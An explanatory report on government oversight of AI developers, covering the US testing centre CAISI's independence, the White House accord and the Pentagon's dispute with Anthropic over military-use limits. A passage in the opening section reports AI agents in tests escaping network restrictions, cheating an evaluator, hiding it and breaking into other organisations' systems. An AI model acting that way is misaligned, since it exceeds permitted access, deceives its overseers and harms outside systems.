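# Government oversight of AI companies and their ties to the state

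## What oversight of AI companies means, and why ties to the state complicate it

Government oversight of AI companies is the power of public bodies to obtain information about the firms that build AI models, judge how those firms behave and have faults corrected. Parliaments, courts and auditors hold the same kind of power over the agencies that deal with the firms. Both kinds of oversight matter because governments also buy the models, make it easier to build data centres, hold shares in some suppliers and work with the developers on secret security projects. As a result, a government often needs something from a company it wants to discipline.

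Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also building such models. The group is small partly because entry is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers by over 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

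### Why governments want to see inside

One worry is misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected technology firms and organisations responsible for critical software. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

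Governments also worry about losing control of AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 the report concluded, on evidence from before December 2025, that existing systems were not capable of this. That conclusion seemed less secure after the summer. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that between May and July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got round network restrictions during tests at OpenAI. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI stopped the agents, so the episode doesn't meet the report's definition of loss of control. But a scientific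 panel set up by the UN General Assembly concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance about more capable systems. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and eventually found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

In all of these cases the company was the first to know, and even the company could be slow. Engineers at OpenAI noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its significance only after an audit in July. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how a model scored on internal tests, and the leading ones have in-house models stronger than any they sell. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains how this can hinder enforcement. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls under the law, then demands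 disclosure, assesses compliance and enforces. If a company uses a model only in-house, the regulator can get stuck at the first step because it has no independent way to learn that the model exists. Outside examiners have a related problem because developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out.

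### Five roles towards one company

A state can be a company's regulator, customer, promoter, investor and security partner at the same time. The US government plays four of these roles for the leading AI developers and has raised the possibility of taking on the other.

As regulator, the US government applies fraud, antitrust and consumer-protection law to AI companies. As customer, it buys their models, and the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026 over the company's limits on military use. As promoter, it lowers the risk of building data centres and power supplies and opens foreign markets to American AI infrastructure. *The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026) counts both as industrial policy on an extraordinary scale. In its newer role as investor, the administration has taken shares in over 20 companies since 2025, according to *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston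 and DeHaven, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute. President Trump has also raised the idea of public stakes in AI developers. In security, the National Security Agency, which both attacks foreign networks and defends American government ones, was reportedly using Mythos by June 2026 to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026).

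The dependence is mutual. Developers need the government's help with chips, electricity, building permits, contracts and access to foreign markets.

Two of the government's roles, regulator and customer, can conflict, as an invented case shows. A government's border service runs its computer defences on a model from a company called Northgate. Another office of the same government tests new models and finds that Northgate's next version would help an amateur break into a power grid's control systems. As regulator, the government should hold back the release until Northgate has repaired the model. But the government is also a customer, and under its contract the old version stops working in six weeks. The border service has no replacement, so its head calls the testers and asks them to hurry.

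A year later the border service wants to use the model to read travellers' private messages, which Northgate's terms forbid. During the contract talks, the government's negotiator mentions that the testers have not yet cleared Northgate's latest release. In the first episode, the government's needs as a customer made its regulator more lenient, whereas here its regulatory power gives it leverage as a customer. Nobody took a bribe in either episode, and possibly nobody broke a written rule.

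Huddleston and DeHaven expect shareholding to make this worse. A regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of a company the government partly owns, and a procurement office may favour that company over its rivals.

### What the terms mean

A *conflict of interest* is a private or institutional interest that could bias a person or body with a public duty, whether or not it does. In the Northgate case, the government has an institutional conflict from the day the border service signs the contract, even if the testers ignore the phone call. An official who owns Northgate shares has a private conflict of interest.

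A *dual mandate* is one public body's duty both to promote an industry and to police it. The testing office would have one if parliament also told it to increase the country's AI exports. The US Justice Department comes close to having one, judging by the National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (2026). The department can pursue AI companies for fraud or anticompetitive conduct. It might also side with the same companies in other cases, since it runs a task force that challenges state AI laws and has moved to intervene in a lawsuit over Colorado's rules on algorithmic decisions.

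*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó uses the term more broadly, for the process through which special interests affect any kind of state intervention. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites his definition and explains why AI is prone to capture: the technology changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for expertise to companies with a stake in the answer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that none of this has to be corrupt. Testers who learned most of what they know from Northgate's engineers may sincerely come to see the risks as Northgate does.

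*Informal coercion* is official pressure that gets a company to comply without a binding legal order. The negotiator's remark about the uncleared release is an example. American courts have dealt with such pressure mainly in cases about speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials can violate the First Amendment, the constitutional protection of free speech, by coercing third parties into shunning an organisation the officials dislike. MTSU's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* explains that Justice Sonia Sotomayor relied on a 1963 case about a Rhode Island commission that had pressured book distributors. Officials may still argue and persuade, but the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes the line between convincing and coercing as fine. A company under pressure to hand over a model early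 or delay a launch would first have to show that the pressure was aimed at its speech.

A state can serve a company's interests (capture) while also pressuring that company to serve the state's (coercion), so more of one need not mean less of the other. For example, Northgate's engineers might help to write a test that keeps smaller rivals out of the market, while the border service uses the same test to force a concession from Northgate.

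People often use *accountability* as a synonym for oversight or openness. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it more narrowly as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum, which might be a court, parliament or audit office, need not impose the consequences itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave the remedy to parliament. Publishing documents is not enough to meet this definition, because no particular body has to scrutinise them. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar distinction about company records. A file that names the person who approved a risky release provides answerability, but it provides accountability only if the explanation can lead to a correction, sanction or other change.

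Accountability in this sense applies to what an actor has already done, whereas oversight can also include intervening beforehand, for instance by stopping a release. An agency may therefore have great power over a company without being accountable to anyone for how it uses that power.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 shows how much the definition excludes. Leaders of six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump told reporters it was morally binding and AI firms should police themselves. A company that dropped its auditor would risk bad publicity. Bovens counts that as a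 consequence, but it is a weak one for a promise of this size.

### The case for closeness and the case for distance

The argument for close cooperation is partly that the companies have the models and much of the expertise. If costs keep growing as they have since 2020, the largest training runs will cost over a billion dollars by 2027, so a government cannot cheaply build its own copy to study. Some of the work also has to stay secret, because testing whether a model can help with a weapon may mean prompting it to do weapons work, and intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that they cannot publish.

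The best AI systems improve from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the result an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may turn out useless or harmful, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed. Officials who talk to the engineers every week can act on partial evidence and change course when they are wrong. Even the Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the Trump administration's methods, accepts that the executive branch may need the power to temporarily restrict a dangerous model.

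Critics see this flexibility as power without rules. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) says the executive can declare a model unfit for release without set criteria, published reasons or any route of appeal. A president could punish a company for its chatbot's politics and justify it as a safety measure. The Cato article also cites Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, who said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". That threat makes it hard to tell which agreements are voluntary. According to CNA's *US approach to regulation of AI is problematic, Sixth Street's Chavez says* (2026), Martin Chavez, a board member of Google's owner Alphabet, objected in June 2026 that outsiders could not see which officials decided on each new model or how they did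 so.

The pattern is older than the present administration. *Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025) describes how presidents of both parties have come to regulate industries directly, often under national-security and emergency powers, where courts defer to them. This is faster than ordinary rulemaking but, the paper argues, less transparent, less accountable and less stable. In June 2026 the administration restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, then lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) treats the episode as a hasty fix, though a defender of cooperation could call it a quick correction. Without published reasons, outsiders have little basis for choosing between them.

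Close ties to the state also let companies help shape the rules. OpenAI published a blueprint for AI governance in June 2026, and at about the same time Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation like that of aircraft and drugs. The L.A. Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) replies that the industry welcomes regulation as long as it has designed the regulation itself. That seems too hasty a judgment of any particular proposal, since a company can support a good rule, but it is a fair reason to want someone outside the company to check the details.

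The critics disagree about what should replace the present arrangement. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency. Huddleston and DeHaven would start from existing law and add few new rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* opposes a central regulator altogether, because AI threatens the income of lawyers, universities, media companies and much of healthcare, and these groups could also try to capture a regulator, a risk that discussions of capture usually miss.

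The arguments for cooperation strongly support giving the government access to models and engineers, but their support for unwritten discretion is much weaker. The government can use company expertise without making the officials who test a model answer to the officials who buy it. Secrecy can justify withholding the contents of a test, but hardly the fact that somebody made a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues would apply that rule to companies' own decision records, and it is hard to see why governments should get a softer one. The need for speed is harder to address, because a court that strikes down an order after three months cannot undo the delay to a company's launch, and an agency that waits for the court may allow the release of a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. That is probably the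 right approach, but much depends on how long the power lasts.

### Five questions for each case

These disagreements are easier to judge in a particular decision than in general. Five questions bring out most of what matters.

1. What legal authority did the government use? A statute with criteria gives the company something to comply with and a court something to apply. An informal request gives them neither.
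2. Who decided, and what else did they want from the company? The answer may be a contract, a rise in the share price or a foreign-policy goal, and any of these can create a conflict of interest.
3. What did the government publish? It might release the order, the reasons and the test results, or only some of these, or nothing.
4. Who could review the decision? Bovens's definition sets the standard here: a reviewer needs the facts, the right to ask questions and some way to bring about consequences.
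5. What could the company refuse? If it could decline at no cost, it cooperated freely. If refusal put contracts or export licences at risk, the arrangement was at least partly coercive, whatever its title. But a company that can refuse everything is not under oversight at all.

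## The US government's AI testing centre and its independence

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office in the US Commerce Department that tests the most capable AI models, often before their public release. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards and has no power to regulate. CAISI cannot fine a developer or hold back a model, so any influence it has comes from its findings and whom it can share them with.

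### From safety institute to standards centre

The Commerce Department set up the office in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, as the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with it in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The institute and its British counterpart also ran a joint pre-release test, which NIST made public.

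In June 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from the testing centre's name. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported, but he also promised that AI systems would stay secure. Observers expected the centre to turn from safety to speeding up AI, but Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that it continued testing.

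The centre's other duties now fit awkwardly with its testing. CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the government, and it also has to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and help secure US dominance of international standards. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists these tasks under the office's latest name, which followed an order from Trump in late September 2026 that agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". This is close to a dual mandate to promote and police the industry, except that the policing consists of measurement without penalties. A laboratory can measure accurately even when its employer hopes for a good result, but outsiders then have more reason to want to see the numbers.

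Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding nearer $15 million, because a government technology fund lent the centre another $10 million over two years. Britain's institute still has almost six times that much money, and more than three times the staff. Either sum is a tiny fraction of the cost of developing one leading model. Transformer still reports that CAISI has some of the best technical people in Washington.

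### How a test works

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, by which time Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated theirs to suit the new administration's priorities. The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that had not yet been released. The total may also include tests of released models, so the number of pre-release tests could be well below 40.

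The developer then gives CAISI access to the model, often in a version with reduced or no safeguards (the filters and trained refusals that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests). If the testers had only the finished product and it refused to write an attack program, they would learn that the refusal worked that time, but not how good an attack the model could write for someone who got round it. So they need to measure the model's ability with the safeguards off and then test the safeguards separately.

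CAISI's joint assessment with Britain of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows what its testing involves. One test asked the model to turn 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, which the most capable models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. A second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) qualifies the second result because nobody was defending the simulated network, but suggests that Kimi K3, which completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, could break into small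 and poorly defended systems by itself.

Staff from other agencies may take part through a task force that CAISI convenes, and some of the work happens in classified settings. The developer learns what the testers found, but any changes are what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", so the company may fix the model, delay it or release it unchanged. Transformer points out that nobody at the company or elsewhere in the government has a legal duty to heed the findings.

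### Two directors and an order to stop publishing

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but he lasted only four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was in open conflict with the Pentagon at the time. The department's version appeared in the conservative Daily Signal. According to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns was still onboarding when officials "decided to move in a different direction" and picked Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term.

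The two accounts are compatible, because the department's gives no reason. A private conflict of interest would have been a respectable one, since Burns would have been judging a recent employer and its competitors. But his CV showed this before he was offered the job, and he could have stayed out of Anthropic's tests. If the Post is right, the White House treated past work for a company it was quarrelling with as a disqualification. That would be a worrying signal in an office that needs to hire people who have built such models.

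The centre's work became less visible later in the spring. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new testing agreements without explanation, according to Transformer. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the article. The pause was to last while officials carried out Executive Order 14409, which gives the National Security Agency a central part in judging models' hacking ability. CAISI would keep testing and share its results inside the government. The instruction came amid growing fear that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told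 the Journal only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

AP's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. On 17 July CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the Kimi K3 assessment followed six days later. In October the centre and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. On 24 November the centre published draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do unaided.

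CAISI still publishes methods, and in July it published results on Chinese models, but reports devoted to American models are missing. Such reports were already scarce. The centre's public evaluations in 2025 and early 2026 included two DeepSeek models and, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, an earlier Moonshot model. So the June order may have taken away less than the headlines implied. But it came just as American models had become good enough at hacking for the public to have a real interest in the results.

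There is a decent security argument for the pause, because a report that describes an unrepaired flaw in a model's safeguards shows attackers what to exploit. Yet NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) publicly reported that a model anyone can download will help to write attack programs. A defender of the policy could reply that American companies can repair their models after a private warning, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded model, so only a public warning is useful for GLM-5.2. That distinction is fair, but it would justify delaying reports on American models until the companies have made repairs, not withholding them indefinitely.

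On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the department promised a permanent successor within weeks. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. That is a little hard to believe, because the department's April statement had called Fall the "next Director" and, at least in the part Mitchell quoted, mentioned no time limit. The centre still had no permanent head in November.

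On 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He backed the National Security Agency's new role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because outside researchers and companies build on its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In early August, five Democratic senators challenged the administration's "opaque standards" for judging security risks (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

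On 13 August, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked the most detailed questions. He asked Lutnick to justify both directors' departures, the removal of the web page and the block on reports. He also complained about an omission from the reports that did appear. Under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, CAISI was to study whether Chinese models repeat party propaganda and publish the results "as appropriate", but the latest evaluations reportedly left this out. Khanna wanted answers by 1 September.

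### Closer to the White House

In October the news site The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the story, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier. If so, Cairncross was already involved in running CAISI when he helped to stop its reports. In November AP reported, citing two former officials, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

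Critics of the move told AP that the White House might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that someone might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, worried instead that if officials treat model safety purely as a matter of national security, decisions will become secret and discretionary, and risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights will be overlooked. Neither AP nor the earlier reports describe anyone changing a test result, and the evidence so far concerns who gets to lead the centre and what it may publish.

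Others see an advantage in being near the president. They expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money, and a White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. A testing office is of little use, however independent, if its results don't reach the people making decisions, and the events of June suggest this was a real problem. When the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and a related model, Fable, CAISI seems to have tested one of them only days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical abilities. According to Transformer, this made little difference, and the decision came out of a contest among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described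 Fall and Cairncross each holding technical meetings in Washington while Cairncross and Bessent clashed over who should lead.

The Commerce Department was not a neutral home for CAISI either. Its main mission is economic growth, and some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI elsewhere for that reason. The AP article calls the centre an independent division, but the centre had little independence from the start. No statute sets out its current duties, so the executive branch can change them at will. The funding argument for moving the centre is weaker, because Congress sets the budget and the White House can ask for more money without moving anyone.

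Coordination is a good reason to include CAISI's testers when the president's staff make decisions about a model, but not to let those staff control what the centre publishes. A scientist can brief the president and publish the data on the same day. The informality of the reporting line is also a problem, because if it exists only as a request, outsiders can't find out who held back a report or why.

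### What a tester loses by depending on others

The voluntary agreements do give CAISI valuable access to unreleased models with the safeguards off. New York state launched its own testing programme in November with more than 80 scientists, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that they can study only what companies disclose publicly. Companies might refuse to give a harsher examiner any access if it had no legal power to demand it.

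A developer can withhold a model from CAISI, hand it over late or limit what the testers see. CAISI might not notice that a model has been withheld if the company uses it only in-house. Because CAISI relies on developers for access to future models, it also has a reason to be lenient about current ones. There is no direct evidence that it has been lenient, and the companies have their own reasons to stay on good terms with it. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That request may well be sincere, but it is also convenient for OpenAI to have a government tester that can't delay a launch.

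Developers also have to consider the rest of the government, which buys their models and can restrict their exports. Emil Michael had influence over both when he made his remark about companies that do not "cooperate". A company that signs a testing agreement may be agreeing freely, or may be seeking goodwill elsewhere in Washington. In either case, CAISI's access depends partly on other officials' powers, and those officials may want something besides an accurate test.

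Losing the freedom to publish probably does more harm, because publicity is the only sanction CAISI has. In Bovens's terms, CAISI can demand an explanation from a company only as far as the company agrees, and it can impose no formal consequence. The closest it can come is an unfavourable report that customers and legislators can read. When the report stays inside the government, the company also gets to describe the test. Mitchell recounts in *SCOOP* that Anthropic announced in June that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This may be accurate, but the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, had just restricted the models over their hacking ability, and outsiders had no report from the centre to check the claim against.

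Secrecy can hide a testing centre's good work as well as its failures. According to Transformer, the safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by Britain's institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI, which has a fraction of the British institute's staff, may have found less, or it may equally have found serious problems and reported them through classified channels. CAISI's public record therefore gives Congress little help in deciding whether the centre deserves a larger budget.

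The silence also makes the published reports less credible. The July assessments look solid, with sample sizes and stated limits, and British testers took part in the one on Kimi K3. But its text reports the leading American models' scores as averages and does not name the models. A foreign government could reasonably suspect a sales pitch when an office with a duty to promote American models publishes detailed criticism of Chinese ones. Publishing matching reports on American models would be the best way to address that suspicion.

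Private auditors will soon take on some of this work. Under the September accord with the White House, the companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and a committee to judge compliance is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked AP what role government testing would then play. One answer is that an examiner the companies do not pay becomes more useful when they pay all the others, provided it can publicly disagree with them.

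For now, Congress is the most likely route to the unpublished results. Khanna wrote as a member of the minority and could only request a reply. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, so they could demand the order that stopped the reports, if it exists in writing. They could also read the evaluations of American models in private, even if there are sound security reasons not to publish them in full.

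## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

In early 2026 the US defence department and Anthropic fell out over who decides how the military may use an AI model. The Pentagon, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions. The Pentagon responded by formally designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets it exclude the company's products on national-security grounds. It issued separate designations under two laws. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as illegal retaliation, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other.

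### From contract to ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the negotiation. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

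Military users had more freedom than ordinary customers and could, for example, use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that kill without a person making the decision). Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. Nobody at the Pentagon had identified the company as a supply chain risk before March 2026.

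In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's own rules forbid it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put such a clause in every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have gone against general policy.

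Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a different reason for each restriction. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, an objection that better models might remove. On surveillance, he argued that lawmakers had written existing law without AI in mind, an objection that gets stronger as models improve. An agency may lawfully hold millions of scattered records about ordinary people, which do limited harm while analysts lack the time to connect them, but a capable model could connect them quickly.

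Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The emails stayed courteous, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But Michael later told the court that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a restriction. This is probably the strongest fact in the Pentagon's favor, because no commander wants to call a software company in the middle of an attack, even if the call would have been necessary only for something the contract forbade.

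Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon before any designation that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

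On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no vendor would ever hold a veto over his department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry towards national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions.

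Lin found these threats inconsistent, because one implies that Anthropic is essential to national security and the other that it is a danger to it. They are not quite contradictory, since a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts. But Hegseth did not mention any security flaw in Claude at the meeting, and both threats were aimed at changing the contract.

On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, though he accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency, on his social media site, to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the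 designation on X and barred everyone who does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

The paperwork followed, with Michael's four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March and Hegseth's formal determination made on 3 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Claude from all systems within 180 days and to keep it out of contractors' work for the department. On 4 March, the day after the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here."

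### Two laws and two lawsuits

Hegseth relied on a law from 2010 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) and another from 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713). Congress passed the 2010 law because it worried that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The law defined a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national-security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. In the 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, Congress wrote "any person" instead of "an adversary", and "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert".

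Both designations required Hegseth to find that excluding Anthropic was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Under the 2010 law he also had to consult procurement officials and explain his decision to congressional committees. The 2018 law normally gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond, but Hegseth declared an urgent national-security interest so that he could act immediately.

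Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because the 2018 law has its own route to court. A supplier excluded under that law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The company challenged the designation under the 2010 law in Lin's court in San Francisco, along with the orders Trump and Hegseth had posted on social media.

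The courts ruled differently from the start. On 26 March Lin suspended every measure challenged in her court, though she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than keeping judges out of military procurement during a war. A CNBC report, relayed in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), said American forces were using Claude in that war, against Iran, even after the talks had collapsed.

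### Judge Lin's judgment: punishment for speaking out

On 27 August Lin decided almost the whole San Francisco case in Anthropic's favour. Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. To prove retaliation, a company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech.

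The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin disagreed, partly because the Supreme Court in *Vullo* had refused to exempt attacks on business relationships from First Amendment scrutiny. Amodei had also been discussing the public question of limits on government use of AI, not only the terms of one contract.

Lin had unusually direct evidence of the government's motive. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin pointed out that the restrictions had been in force for two years while officials praised the product and cleared the company for classified work. Government lawyers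 had also told her that the Pentagon feared secret changes to a model regardless of the contract's terms, so she concluded that accepting the clause would not have protected Anthropic.

The four-page memorandum was the only analysis behind the designation, and Michael wrote it after the public announcements. The main risk he cited was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not do so, because a deployed model does not change, Anthropic has no access to it, and any replacement must first pass the Pentagon's tests.

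The government then cited the risk that a future model might contain a hidden flaw. This concern has some basis, since tests can miss a behaviour that someone has deliberately concealed, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other developer's model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and it had no evidence that the company had ever tried to interfere with an operation.

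Lin also found that the government had violated due process by damaging Anthropic's reputation and ending its eligibility for federal work without first telling the company the case against it. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the government's actions only through the lawsuit, although a short exchange beforehand could have corrected the technical mistake. Lin saw no emergency that justified acting without notice.

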